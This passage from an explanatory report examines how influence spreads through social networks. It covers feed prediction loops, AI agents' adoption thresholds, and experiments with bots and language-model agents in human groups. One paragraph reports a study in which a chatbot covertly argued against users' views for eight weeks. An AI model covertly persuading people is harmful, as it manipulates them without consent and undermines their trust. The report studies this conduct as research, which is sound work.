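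Carla's shift has grown by about 36 per cent, though nobody aimed anything new at her. She still has no account, so opting out can give only limited protection. Her shift grew because Ben, who used to return part of the way to 0 between conversations, now returns part of the way to a mixture of 0 and his own recent opinion, which already contains some of Ana's. The service had no goal for Ben's opinion and predicted it as accurately as it could.

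Wu and colleagues study this kind of prediction loop in general. They prove that the loop settles if the service predicts everyone's last opinion perfectly, the network is connected, and at least one person gives some weight to their starting opinion. It settles more slowly when people are more susceptible to the platform.

Higher platform susceptibility also makes people's opinions more alike. In a network where everyone has the same number of ties and the same susceptibilities, raising platform susceptibility reduces the variance of final opinions (how spread out they are) but leaves the average unchanged. An investigator who compared only average opinion before and after a change in the service could therefore miss a large effect. As platform susceptibility approaches 1, everyone converges on a single opinion. This happens in any connected network where peer susceptibilities lie strictly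 between 0 and 1, even if its members would keep disagreeing under the ordinary Friedkin-Johnsen model.

Predictions can also link people who do not listen to each other. Suppose the service observes only one connected group and shows everyone else content that matches the group's average opinion. Wu and colleagues prove that changing one group member's innate opinion would change the final opinion of an outsider who has a peer susceptibility of 0 but some platform susceptibility. This is the route described in the previous section, where a recommender learns from some people and predicts for others. The effect is above zero but may be very small, since each member of a large group contributes little to the average.

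Wu and colleagues' result on steering is the closest to Carla's case. When the service shows one person a fixed opinion and predicts accurately for the others, the effect on somebody who ignores the platform grows with everyone else's platform susceptibility. They prove this for a fully connected network, where everyone has a tie to everyone else. They assume that all innate opinions are 0, that peer susceptibility is equal, and that people talk long enough between updates for their opinions to settle. Ana and Carla have no tie, so the theorem does not cover their chain, although the calculation above gives the same pattern.

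Percentage increases can mislead here. In a fully connected group of 1,000 people with Ana's numbers, someone who ignores the platform ends at 0.0002 if the others ignore it too, and at about 0.0011 if the others have a platform susceptibility of 0.9. The second figure is more than five times the first, but still far too small to notice in one person. The total shift across the group, however, grows from 0.4 to about 2.2, which is equivalent to fully converting about two people instead of less than half of one.

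Wu and colleagues also simulated the loop on two real networks. One had 1,789 Yelp users who had reviewed the same oyster restaurant and had friends among its other reviewers. Their star ratings served as innate opinions. The other had 2,163 members of the social network Pokec, with opinions about smoking inferred from their profiles. The simulations used perfect prediction and three methods that predicted the opinions of 20 per cent of the people from those of the rest: a simple average and two statistical models. With platform susceptibility at 1, opinions drew together under all four methods. On the Pokec network, which is not fully connected, steering a random tenth of the members towards an opinion of 1 also moved a person who ignored the platform. Repeated retraining shifted that person's opinion further than a single period of conversation did.

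So the effects do not require perfect prediction or a tie between every pair of people. But only the ties and the innate opinions came from real data. Nobody observed Yelp users changing their opinions, and Wu and colleagues chose the susceptibilities themselves, by default around 0.9, close to the maximum.

How the platform pulls on people is also a modelling choice. In this model, a post pulls hardest on the people who disagree with it most. To represent confirmation bias, *On personal recommendations in social networks* (2026) instead uses a pull that weakens when a recommendation is far from what a person already thinks. Under this rule, posts at 1 might hardly move Ana from 0, while posts at 0.3 might move her quite a lot.

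### When distortion grows instead of settling

Averages have a built-in limit. Nobody can end up with a more extreme opinion than anything that people started with or the platform showed them. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, consider what happens if circulation magnifies an error as well as spreading it. They follow two quantities: the average *distortion* in society, meaning how far people's beliefs are from the truth, and the distortion in an AI system's output. In each period people pick up distortion from one another and from the AI, and the AI then retrains partly on what people now believe. In their model, distortion dies out if

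(1 − d) × [(1 − u) × g + u × (1 − f)] < 1.

Here *d* is the share of distortion that people correct or forget in each period, and *u* is the share of their information that comes from AI. The factor *g* measures how much resharing and ranking magnify what people pass on to each other, and *f* is the share of the AI's distortion filtered out before it reaches the public.

Suppose people correct a fifth of the distortion in each period, get 30 per cent of their information from AI, and magnify what they pass on by a factor of 1.2. With no filter, the left-hand side is 0.8 × (0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3) = 0.91, and errors fade. If the factor is 1.5, the result is 1.08, and errors grow. Filtering out a third of the AI's distortion would bring the result down to exactly 1.

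Bos and Bosi's formula does not support their conclusion that a society stable without AI needs stronger filtering as AI's share of information grows. Without AI, the condition for stability is (1 − d) × g < 1. If a society meets it, the full expression with no filter is a weighted average of (1 − d) × g and (1 − d), which are both below 1, so it is below 1 too. In a society unstable without AI, more AI reduces the need for a filter. In the example with a factor of 1.5, raising AI's share from 30 to 60 per cent lowers the result from 1.08 to 0.96.

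This happens because the model treats AI content as a replacement for human conversation, and magnifies only the conversation. If AI content were added to conversation instead, the first example would give 0.8 × (1.2 + 0.3) = 1.2, and AI would make a stable society unstable. The case for filtering in this model depends on whether people who use AI talk less to each other, which researchers can measure.

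Homophily affects the timing but not the condition. In a town of like-minded clusters, a local error takes longer to fade, so the AI has more chances to learn from it. The prediction of unlimited growth should not be taken literally, because Bos and Bosi's equations are an approximation for beliefs already close to the truth.

### All-or-nothing changes

Averaging suits opinions that shift by degrees. But Carla either signs a petition for the car ban or she doesn't, and researchers often use a *threshold model* for choices like that. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026) describes the version that the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed, in which each person joins in once enough others have joined for the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks. The number of others they need is their threshold, and it differs from person to person.

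Five neighbours on a hypothetical street have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, where a threshold is the number of others who must sign before that person will. The person with threshold 0 signs unprompted, which is enough for the person with threshold 1, and so on until all five have signed. On the next street the thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4. Only the person with threshold 0 signs there, because everyone else needs at least two others to sign first. A survey of attitudes would find the two streets almost identical.

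If a feed makes one person on the second street slightly keener, so that their threshold falls from 2 to 1, all five neighbours sign, three of them because somebody else's feed changed. A small push on one person always has a small effect on the others under the averaging rule, but under a threshold rule it may have no effect or change the whole street. The investigator cannot tell which will happen without knowing everyone's threshold fairly exactly. Investigators need field experiments, rather than models, to establish which behaviours require this kind of reinforcement.

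### Networks that include AI agents

Some of the accounts around a person may belong to AI agents, programs that make choices on someone's behalf. The agents' thresholds then help determine what spreads. *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (Feng, Hitz and colleagues, 2025) compares such thresholds with those of people. It uses data from an earlier study in which 277 people chose between policies on carbon capture and 284 chose between messaging apps, always with the option of choosing none. Each option showed how many of the participant's peers already supported or used it. Feng and colleagues gave five language models the same kind of choices and told each model to answer as a particular participant, based on that person's age, gender, education and income.

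From these choices they estimated how much each person or model valued each feature, and then worked out a threshold:

(value of the status quo − value of the option's own features) ÷ (value of having all one's peers adopt it).

Suppose someone values their current app 2 points more than a new app's features, and having all their friends on the new app would be worth another 5 points to them. They will switch once 2/5, or 40 per cent, of their friends have.

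All five models had lower thresholds than the people in both experiments, and they responded more strongly to popularity. In the policy experiment, popularity accounted for 13 per cent of total feature importance for people and between 24 and 51 per cent for four of the models. The figure for GPT-5 mini was 12 per cent, but each additional supporter still had more effect on it than on a person.

Feng and colleagues then simulated how the policies and apps would spread through 18 friendship networks of American school students. They gave human thresholds to some positions in each network and a model's thresholds to the others, and made 1 per cent of positions seeds. The policies and apps spread further in networks with more agents, which Feng and colleagues call the "amplifier effect". When GPT-3.5 agents held a fifth of the positions, policies gained 1.14 times as much support on average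 as in an all-human network, and messaging apps gained 2.22 times as many users.

Those totals include the agents, which adopt more readily than people, so the totals would rise even if every human made the same choice as before. The figure of 2.22 is therefore not the size of the effect on people. Measuring that effect would require counting adopters only in the human positions. The simulations also assume that people give an agent's choice the same weight as a friend's, but people who recognise an agent might discount its choice or trust it more. The thresholds come from five models' answers to survey questions. Those models are not among today's strongest, and Feng and colleagues expect that thresholds may differ as models change.

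Another problem with describing an agent by the share of peers it needs is that 2 adopters among 10 contacts count for as much as 20 among 100. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tested this on Mistral 7B, a small open model. They told the model how many accounts it followed and how many of those had shared a political post, then asked whether it would share the post too, repeating each combination 200 times. The model shared a post at most 1 per cent of the time when 2 of 10 contacts had shared it, but between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had.

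The content of the post made the most difference when few contacts had shared it. When one of three contacts had shared a post about gun rights, the model passed it on 82 per cent of the time. Under the same conditions, it passed on each of the other three posts at most 23 per cent of the time. This difference affected how the posts spread on a sparse network of 1,000 agents. The gun-rights post jumped to 73 per cent of the network once about 1.6 per cent of the agents were seeds, while the spread of the other posts grew gradually with the number of seeds. A forecast that used only the proportion of contacts who had shared the post did not predict the jump. Forecasts that also used the number of contacts came close to the full simulations on every network that Baumann and Starnini tried.

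Feng and colleagues' simulations set thresholds only as shares of an agent's friends, on networks where some students have many more friends than others. The size of their amplifier effect might therefore change if the thresholds varied with the number of friends. The success of Baumann and Starnini's forecasts is less surprising given that their agents had no memory and knew only what the prompt told them. The measurements covered everything those agents could respond to, which no survey could do for Ben.

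Who endorses a claim also affects whether an agent accepts it. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, asked two small models whether they accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, given how many of ten peers had accepted it. The probability of acceptance followed an S-shaped curve, staying low for the first few endorsers and then rising steeply. In the main model, a plausible forecast needed three expert endorsers, or more than nine unreliable ones, to reach a 50 per cent chance of acceptance. The instructions had an even larger effect, as agents told to be credulous accepted a forecast after one endorsement, while those told to be highly sceptical never did.

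In networks of 30 agents, Banerjee and Moghaddas found the pattern expected of a complex contagion. When a forecast was neither sure to spread nor sure to fail, it reached an average of 67 per cent of agents if their contacts tended to know each other, and 43 per cent if ties were nearly random. In another test, they added agents that never gave up the belief until everyone held it, then gradually removed that pressure. The remaining agents kept the belief, even when the forecast was implausible. If a human group behaved this way, an investigator who arrived after the pressure ended would find people still holding the belief but nothing pushing it.

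Adding agents does not always strengthen an effect. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems to steer cooperation* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) models a game in which each player gains by refusing to help a neighbour, though both would be better off if both helped. The human players in the model tend to copy neighbours who are doing well, but they do not copy the bots, which occupy random positions. "Neutral" bots neither help nor harm anyone, while reciprocating bots reward people who cooperate and punish those who do not.

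In simulations with 800 positions and four neighbours each, cooperation among the people was highest when bots held about 40 to 50 per cent of the positions. With few bots, uncooperative players could still exploit helpful neighbours, and with too many, cooperative people had trouble forming clusters and spreading their behaviour. Neutral bots produced the same pattern just by occupying positions between people. For a favour that costs 2 and is worth 7 to the recipient, the ratio in these simulations, Fu and colleagues' formulas put the smallest share of bots that makes cooperation more common than refusal at about 5 per cent for reciprocating bots and 17 per cent for neutral ones.

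Fu and colleagues measured cooperation among people, while Feng and colleagues measured total adoption, so this result does not contradict the amplifier effect. But it does mean investigators cannot assume that doubling the number of artificial accounts doubles their influence, or even that the influence keeps the same direction. Fu and colleagues' formulas apply when payoffs only slightly affect whom people copy, and the best share of bots depends on the costs and benefits of helping.

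### What a calculation can establish

An investigator can use a model to show that a suspected route is too weak to explain what happened. In the three-person chain without the prediction loop, Carla's opinion can never pass 0.4, Ana's starting opinion, however susceptible each person is to their peers. If all three are equally susceptible, it cannot pass 0.1. So if Carla has moved by 0.3, either Ana is unusually stubborn and the other two are unusually easy to sway, or something else also influenced Carla. The investigator could check the first possibility by asking how the three responded to each other on other subjects.

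The calculation also shows how large a study would have to be. If opinions in the town have a standard deviation of 0.25, an experiment would need nearly 900 people in Carla's position in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 0.033. If a study of fifty families found nothing, that would be very weak evidence that the feed had no effect.

A model cannot show that the feed influenced Carla, even if its prediction for her is exactly right. The prediction loop, in which the service learns from Ben, put her at 0.045. She would also reach 0.045 without the loop if everyone's peer susceptibility were 0.60 instead of 0.50, so her opinion alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct. Measuring Ben would help, because he would be at 0.091 with the loop and 0.075 without it, but a gap that small is hard to detect in one person.

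Replacing the equations with language models that play the townspeople makes the simulation more detailed but does not solve this. Feng and colleagues' results suggest it would overestimate how far things spread, because the models they tested were easier to sway than the people.

The chain also assumes that anything Carla learns from Ana comes through Ben. Kozitsin and Proskurnikov point out that researchers still know little about whether friends of friends have an effect of their own, particularly on large online networks. If a feed showed Carla's other friends what Ana had liked, the chain would leave out part of Ana's influence, even if the susceptibilities were measured more precisely.

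## What planned interventions in networks have achieved

The calculation gives only a range of possible effects. An investigator can narrow that range using the results of deliberate attempts to change behaviour through social ties. Health workers, marketers and researchers have chosen seeds or placed software among people, varied the details at random, and measured the effects on everyone else.

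The organisers of these interventions chose what they wanted to spread and often picked people and places that suited it, advantages that a feed usually lacks. If the interventions had only small effects on people the organisers never contacted, a claim that a feed had a large indirect effect needs strong evidence. But a feed can influence most of a person's friends at once and keep doing so for years, which few experimenters have the means to do.

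### Health advice in Honduran villages

Mapping a whole network to find good seeds is slow and expensive. A cheaper method is to pick people at random, ask each to name a friend, and use those friends as the seeds. It relies on the *friendship paradox*, which is that, on average, people's friends have more friends than they do.

Suppose Ben has four friends who know only him. Ben has four ties and each friend has one, so a person picked at random from the five has 1.6 ties on average. If we instead ask that person to name a friend and use the friend as the seed, four times out of five we will be asking one of Ben's friends, who can only name Ben. Seeds chosen this way have 3.4 ties on average (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1), and we can find them without mapping the network.

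Kim, Hwong and colleagues (2015), in *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change*, compared three ways of choosing whom to target in 32 Honduran villages with 5,773 participants. They introduced two products, multivitamins and chlorine for purifying water, to 5 per cent of the people in a village. For each product, these people were random villagers in nine villages, nominated friends in another nine, and the villagers most often named as contacts in nine more.

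Each seed received the product, instructions and four tickets to give to friends or relatives outside the household. A local shop exchanged each ticket for the same product, for a small fee, and gave the new user four more tickets to pass on. Every ticket had its own number, so the researchers knew who had redeemed it and when.

Villagers redeemed 74.3 per cent of the vitamin tickets where the seeds were nominated friends, 66.2 per cent where they were random, and 61.0 per cent where they were the most-named people. Kim and colleagues report a gain from seeding nominated friends only for the vitamins. The most-named seeds did worst, although they had been named by more than twice as many people as the random seeds had. Airoldi and Christakis (2024), in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, suggest that this can happen because popular people tend to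 know each other, so seeds chosen for popularity cluster in the middle of the network and reach many of the same people.

Airoldi and Christakis ran a much larger trial, with 24,702 people in 176 villages. Community health workers visited selected households every month for 22 months to give advice on pregnancy, newborn care and childhood illness. They randomly assigned each village a share of households to be visited (0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 75 or 100 per cent) and a method of selecting them, either at random or by friendship nomination. The method makes no difference at 0 or 100 per cent, so there were 22 villages at each of those levels and 11 in each of the other twelve combinations.

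A separate team surveyed all the participants, whether or not their household had received visits. The survey covered 117 outcomes (68 on knowledge, 44 on practices and 5 on attitudes). The visits had a significant effect on 33 of these outcomes in the households that received them. In the villages where health workers visited every household, 50.7 per cent of answers about the importance of exclusive breastfeeding were correct, compared with 29.5 per cent where they visited none. The gap was only about 7 percentage points for knowing to treat diarrhoea with zinc.

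Airoldi and Christakis found a significant spillover for 18 of the 117 outcomes. Elsewhere in the article they count 49, of which only 13 also showed a significant direct effect. It is hard to see how advice could change the neighbours of people it did not change, although a test can miss a real effect in noisy data. With 117 tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about six would be significant by chance. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that something spread than that any particular outcome did.

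Friendship nomination also helped less than the headline results suggest. It was more efficient than random selection for 34 outcomes, where it achieved the same result by targeting a share of households 7.4 percentage points smaller. Across 113 outcomes measured in households that nobody visited, like Carla's, the average reduction was 1.5 points. The advantage was larger in villages with few seeds.

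Airoldi and Christakis also conclude that advising a well-chosen fraction of a village could do as much good as advising everyone. In villages with full coverage, 98.7 per cent of answers agreed that a woman should be at least 18 when she has her first child. Agreement was 98.4 per cent in villages where about a third of the households were chosen by friendship nomination. But with agreement this high, the belief may have been common before the visits started. Two levels of coverage may also differ in their effects even when a noisy trial finds no significant difference between them.

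The most relevant finding for Carla is that 11 of the 44 practices showed a significant spillover from households one tie away and 10 from households further off, with the effect shrinking over distance. This is randomised evidence that influence can reach friends of friends, which the Framingham study of obesity could not provide. However, the network map recorded only people's close friends and those they spent free time with or confided in. In a village of a few hundred people, two households that are two steps apart on the map may still talk directly, for example at the shop.

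Someone two steps away in a network can influence a person directly, without going through the contact they share. *Indirect social influence and diffusion of innovations* (Miranda, Pereda and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which 592 people, in 21 sessions, earned money if their group settled on one of two colours. In one version, players saw the current colours of two direct contacts. In the other versions, they also saw the colours of two people who were two, three or four steps away. By the third round, 88.8 per cent of players who could see people two or three steps away had at some point adopted the colour that started out rare, compared with 84.5 per cent of those who saw only direct contacts.

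Miranda and colleagues estimate that people two steps away had about two-thirds as much influence as direct contacts, and people three steps away about one-third. The decline with distance is uncertain, because their estimate for four steps was higher than for three. Players who saw distant people's choices also saw four colours instead of two, and the extra information may have helped by itself. Even so, players responded to people they had no tie to, because the screen showed them those people's choices.

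### One friend or two

The village trials varied how many people received an intervention, but not how many of a particular person's friends did. In *Complex Contagion in Social Networks*, Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025) varied the number of friends through a marketing campaign. The campaign encouraged randomly chosen mobile phone customers to share a coupon for a data product, a method called peer encouragement. Some people had one friend who was encouraged and others had two. Friends were people they had called or texted in the previous three months. The main analysis covered about 2.5 million people.

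About 0.1 per cent of people redeemed a voucher within a week if no encouraged friend had done so first. One friend who had adopted the product raised this by 1.0 percentage point, and two raised it by 6.0 points. If the two friends' effects had been independent, the increase would have been about 2 points. The second friend added about five times as much as the first. This kind of reinforcement defines a complex contagion, and the study was large enough to measure it among people with real ties.

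Even so, about 94 per cent of the people with two adopting friends did not redeem a voucher that week. The campaign could only encourage the friends to adopt, and most of them did not. In a check that left out about 6 per cent of the observations, having one encouraged friend, whether or not that friend adopted, raised adoption by 0.07 points, and having two raised it by 0.40.

Lee and colleagues point out that a seller gains little from this reinforcement, because two of a person's friends rarely both adopt. Suppose a person has two encouraged friends, each with a 10 per cent chance of adopting. There is an 18 per cent chance that exactly one adopts and a 1 per cent chance that both do. Multiplying these chances by the measured effects gives 0.18 percentage points from one friend adopting and 0.06 from both adopting. If each friend had a 50 per cent chance, the contributions would be 0.5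 and 1.5 points. Few marketing campaigns persuade half of someone's friends, but a feed that most of them read every day might.

Friends who had more contacts in common with a person also had more influence on them. The coupon could also have reached the person through those shared contacts, but Lee and colleagues calculate that this indirect route would add far too little to explain the difference, because both people along it would have to adopt.

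The study by Lee and colleagues also shows how easily sharing on an open network can outweigh influence between friends. A few customers posted their voucher codes in an online community, and four codes had 10 to 50 times as many activations as the others. The researchers could remove these cases because every voucher had a unique code. An investigator studying opinions about a car ban would have no such code to show whether Carla got an argument from Ben or from a poster.

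Farming is probably the best comparison for changes that demand more than redeeming a coupon. Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2020) used a threshold model to choose which farmers in Malawi to teach about a new agricultural technology, and followed adoption in 200 villages for three years. Their results fit a model in which many farmers need to learn from several people before they adopt. If the farmers taught first are badly placed in the network, too few others hear about the technology from enough people, and adoption can stall.

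### Software that joins the group

Unlike these field studies, which used people as seeds, the experiment in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) used simple programs. It produced the earlier finding about slightly random bots. The 4,000 participants played in 230 networks of 20 positions. Each player chose green, orange or purple, and the group succeeded when no two neighbours had the same colour. Players saw only their neighbours' colours, had five minutes, and earned more the sooner the group finished.

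Groups often got stuck. Every player might have chosen the best colour available given their neighbours' colours, yet two neighbours still clashed. To resolve the clash, someone had to make a choice that looked wrong based on what they could see. In most sessions, three bots replaced three people. The bots normally chose whichever colour caused the fewest clashes, but in some sessions they picked at random 10 or 30 per cent of the time. Shirado and Christakis also varied whether the bots had central, peripheral or random positions.

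Only bots that held central positions and acted randomly 10 per cent of the time made a clear difference. They cut the median time to a solution from 232.4 seconds to 103.1, and 17 of 20 groups finished, compared with 20 of 30 without bots. Bots that never acted randomly made the people around them less willing to experiment, which kept the group stuck for longer. Bots that acted randomly 30 per cent of the time unsettled the whole network. With 10 per cent randomness, conflicts got stuck less often, even between people with no tie to a bot.

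The evidence for the improvement in speed is only moderate. Shirado and Christakis compared nine kinds of bot with the all-human groups, and one comparison was significant (p = 0.015). If the bots had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result that strong would be about one in eight. An overall test did suggest that the conditions differed (p = 0.024).

In a later experiment, bots changed which people were connected. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, put 1,024 people in 64 groups of 16 to play 30 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, a player could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give every neighbour 10 cents, or keep the money. Some pairs of players also had a chance to form or break a tie. In most of the groups with bots, each person started with a tie to one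 bot, and some of the bots offered that person extra chances to change their ties, which the person could refuse.

| What the bots did | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No bots present | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Offered changes to ties at random | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Offered new ties to people who cooperated | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Offered to cut ties to people who did not cooperate | 60.4% | 79.4% |

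The rise from 60.4 to 79.4 per cent understates the effect, because cooperation fell steeply in the groups without bots and ended 43 points below the groups where it rose. But cooperation also held steady in groups with bots that made offers at random. Much of the gap may therefore come from having more chances to change partners, regardless of what the bots recommended. Choosing whom to cut off was associated with a further 11 points, but each condition had only eight groups.

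Introducing uncooperative people to cooperative ones gave freeloaders more people to exploit. The bots influenced everyone's behaviour somewhat by changing which people met, without arguing for cooperation. Bots that only set an example, by always cooperating or by copying what their neighbour had done in the previous round, did not stop cooperation from declining. A service that suggests contacts could influence behaviour in a similar way by accident, and auditing what its accounts post would not reveal it.

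In both games, though, the players were strangers who had money at stake, could see at once what their neighbours did, and had no long-held view to give up. The results show that a few programs can change how people treat each other, but the percentages may differ in a family or a town.

### Groups that include language models

These bots followed fixed rules. Newer experiments use language models, which can read and answer what people write. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked groups of 24 to describe an abstract shape. Each group included 0, 3, 8, 12 or 18 language-model agents. In each of 40 rounds, random pairs wrote their descriptions separately, then saw each other's description and a score for how similar they were.

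Chen and colleagues measured consensus as the average similarity of the final descriptions. It was 0.695 in the all-human group. Consensus was 8 per cent higher with three agents, but 23 per cent lower with eight and 14.5 per cent lower with twelve. With 18 agents it was 0.725, close to the level with three.

The groups with 3 and 18 agents agreed about equally well, but on different vocabulary. With 3 agents, the shared vocabulary included words such as "rabbit" and "sit". With 18, it consisted of geometric terms such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical", and the people reported less agreement with the final description. The agents' wording started out more similar than the people's and changed less in the early rounds. People were less willing to adopt wording from a partner they took to be an AI, except in the group with 18 agents.

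Measuring only how much a group agreed would therefore miss the change in what it agreed on. The experiment's main weakness is that it appears to have had only one group per condition. The 12.5 per cent condition had three agents in total, which means one group, and the other statistics fit this pattern too. A group may settle on a rabbit because someone happened to mention a rabbit early on. The statistical tests compare people within these groups, so they can't show how much the results would vary if Chen and colleagues ran each condition again.

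Consensus also depended on the model, rising from 0.534 to 0.725 when a smaller model from the same family took the eight places. Chen and colleagues think this is because the smaller model could not keep its wording consistent from round to round, and so influenced the people less.

Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, studied the disputed question of whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. They placed statements for and against in a grid of 25 positions. At each step, a new participant took over a position, read the statements next to it, picked the one that the group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it. After eight steps, polarisation (the variance of opinions scored as −1, 0 or 1) was 0.45 in a network of people, 0.20 in a network that was half people and half Grok agents, and 0.36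 on average in networks of Grok agents alone.

The gap of 0.25 between the human and mixed networks could easily be chance, so it does not show that AI agents calm a debate. Gaubert and colleagues ran each of these networks only once, and they call the results preliminary. They ran the all-Grok network 21 times, and the uncertainty they report for its average implies that single runs typically differed from that average by about 0.3, which is more than the gap.

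Low polarisation can also occur without compromise. In the mixed network, statements denying the link between red meat and disease disappeared, leaving only supportive and neutral ones. The instructions asked people what the group would accept, so the experiment tracked how statements changed as they passed from one participant to the next, not whether anyone changed their mind.

### Awards from strangers on Reddit

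On an open platform, a simple intervention had little or no effect. Reddit is a discussion site where members can give each other awards, which appear as badges on posts or comments. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave awards worth a dollar to fairly inexperienced members, from an account that either looked human or announced itself as a bot. A short private message praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery. The eight combinations of account and message, plus a group that received no award, made nine conditions, with 2,442 observations in all.

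Over the next 12 hours, no type of award made recipients write more than people who received none, and the awards generally did not bring recipients' later posts more votes or replies. People who won a bot's lottery wrote fewer (p = 0.027) and shorter (p = 0.009) contributions, with a less positive tone. When a human-looking account gave someone an award praising their moral integrity, more votes from other members followed (p = 0.048).

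Oda and colleagues had planned to correct for the number of comparisons but reported uncorrected results. They acknowledge that the gain in votes disappears under a stricter test. The apparent harm from the bot's lottery is similarly uncertain, because it is one of many comparisons among nine conditions. Activity on Reddit also comes in bursts, so groups of about 270 people may have been too small to show a weak effect.

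An earlier experiment on Reddit found that awards made people contribute more. It used anonymous awards and a sample about three times as large for only two conditions, and it ran before Reddit replaced its award system. Oda and colleagues suggest that a message from a named account may have looked like an invitation to chat. Many recipients wrote back, far more often to the human-looking account than to the bot.

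The lack of a downstream effect is weak evidence about whether behaviour spreads on Reddit, because the awards did not make the recipients more active and so gave others no extra activity to copy. Airoldi and Christakis likewise argue that, in the villages they studied, there is no reason to expect a strong effect on neighbours where advice did not change the people who received it. The Reddit award was also a symbol from a stranger, with a message of at most 100 characters. The experiment did not test a conversation, let alone a series of conversations with someone the recipient trusts.

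### Why some interventions spread and others did not

The studies differ in at least four ways that could explain their results.

| Study | Ties among the people | Contact | What people could take up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Existing friends and relatives | One visit, then tickets | Vitamins or chlorine for a small fee |
| Airoldi and Christakis | Households in one village | Monthly visits for 22 months | Health knowledge and practices |
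| Lee and colleagues | People who already called or texted each other | Encouragement to share a coupon | A mobile data product |
| Shirado and Christakis, colour game | Strangers in a paid game | Constant, for up to five minutes | A colour |
| Shirado and Christakis, public goods game | Strangers in a paid game | Offers over 30 rounds | Paying to help neighbours |
| Oda and colleagues | Mostly strangers on an open platform | One award | Nothing specific |

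*Strength of tie* probably matters most outside the laboratory. Phone customers responded more to friends with whom they shared other friends. *A 120 Million Person Follow-Up to a 61 Million Person Experiment* (2015) describes two randomised trials on Facebook during American elections, checked against public voting records, and concludes that strong ties were instrumental in getting people to vote. So an intervention on an open platform can still have an effect if it works through people who are close to each other. Strangers influenced each other in the games too, but there the players' earnings depended on what their neighbours did.

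Repetition helps most when it comes from several people. In the coupon campaign, a second adopting friend had a much larger effect than the first, and Malawian farmers often needed more than one teacher. Repetition from a single source can achieve little. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a field experiment from 2026, gave 3,160 people a chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Their attitudes shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation.

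How hard something was to adopt mattered in the Honduran villages, where knowledge spread more readily than practices, and practices gained more from a rise in the share of households visited. Redeeming a coupon is easy, yet a second friend still made a large difference. Changing one's mind about a car ban is easy in private but may be hard at a dinner where everyone else drives.

Closed games and open platforms differ partly in how much attention people pay to an intervention. Players in a colour game have nothing else to look at, while the recipient of an award on Reddit may never read the message. Recipients who replied to the human-looking account's awards for moral integrity later contributed more than the group without awards. But people who answer messages may be more active anyway, so this doesn't show that the award worked on those who noticed it.

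No study varied all four of these features, so comparing the studies cannot show how much each one contributes. The covert chatbot is the most useful comparison for a system that influences people without their noticing, although that study measured only direct influence. In the three-person chain, without the prediction loop, Carla's opinion moved one-seventh as far as Ana's. If a feed moved Ana by 0.034 standard deviations, Carla would therefore move by about 0.005. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that shift, an experiment would need more than 650,000 people in Carla's position in each of two groups. If the feed moved Ana as much as the open conversation did, about 6,000 in each group would be enough.

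## Telling influence from similarity in observed data

Few investigators can run an experiment with thousands of people in Carla's position. More often they have a record of who knows whom and who changed when. It is easy to find friends in such a record who changed together, but that does not show that one changed the other.

### Three explanations for one pattern

Friends may change together because of influence, homophily or shared surroundings. Shalizi and Thomas illustrate all three with the parents' question: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian might jump because his friend Joey did, because both enjoy taking risks, or because the bridge is falling down.

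The difference matters to anyone who wants to intervene. Holding Joey back keeps Ian on the bridge only if Joey influenced him. Correcting the tilt in Ana's feed protects Ben if her change of mind caused his, but not if they simply share a love of cycling or read the same newspaper.

The type of tie affects which rival explanation is more serious. Ana and Ben chose each other as friends, so homophily is an obvious worry. Ben and Carla are siblings who did not choose each other, but they had the same upbringing and may have the same neighbours. Homophily can still play a role between siblings, because those who think alike may talk more often. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* points out that similarity affects whether ties form, how strong they are and how long they last.

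### An example with no influence at all

A hypothetical group has 1,000 people, each with one friend in it. Half of them have an unrecorded trait, such as a fondness for cycling. People with the trait have a 60 per cent chance of coming to support the car ban, and everyone else has a 5 per cent chance. Friends never discuss the ban, but in 80 per cent of friendships both people have the trait or both lack it.

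A person with the trait therefore has a supportive friend 49 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.05), and a person without it 16 per cent of the time. On average, the group looks like this:

| | Friend supports the ban | Friend does not |
|---|---|---|
| People with the trait | 245, of whom 147 support it | 255, of whom 153 support it |
| People without the trait | 80, of whom 4 support it | 420, of whom 21 support it |
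| Everyone | 325, of whom 151 support it (46%) | 675, of whom 174 support it (26%) |

People with a supportive friend are 21 percentage points more likely to support the ban, although nobody influenced anybody. The gap disappears within each of the first two rows, where support is 60 per cent in one and 5 per cent in the other, whatever the friend thinks. An investigator who knew about the trait would correctly find no effect, but one who didn't would see support nearly double and wrongly infer influence. A larger sample would only make that conclusion look more certain.

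Knowing who changed first does not show whether one friend influenced the other. If the trait makes people change at different speeds, one friend in each pair will usually change before the other. The injured students Pat and Lee gained weight months apart, each because of their own injury.

### Why the data alone cannot settle it

The economist Charles Manski described a related difficulty in 1993. Suppose a person's opinion depends on the group's average opinion, on a measured trait of their own (days spent cycling each week, perhaps) and on the group's average for that trait:

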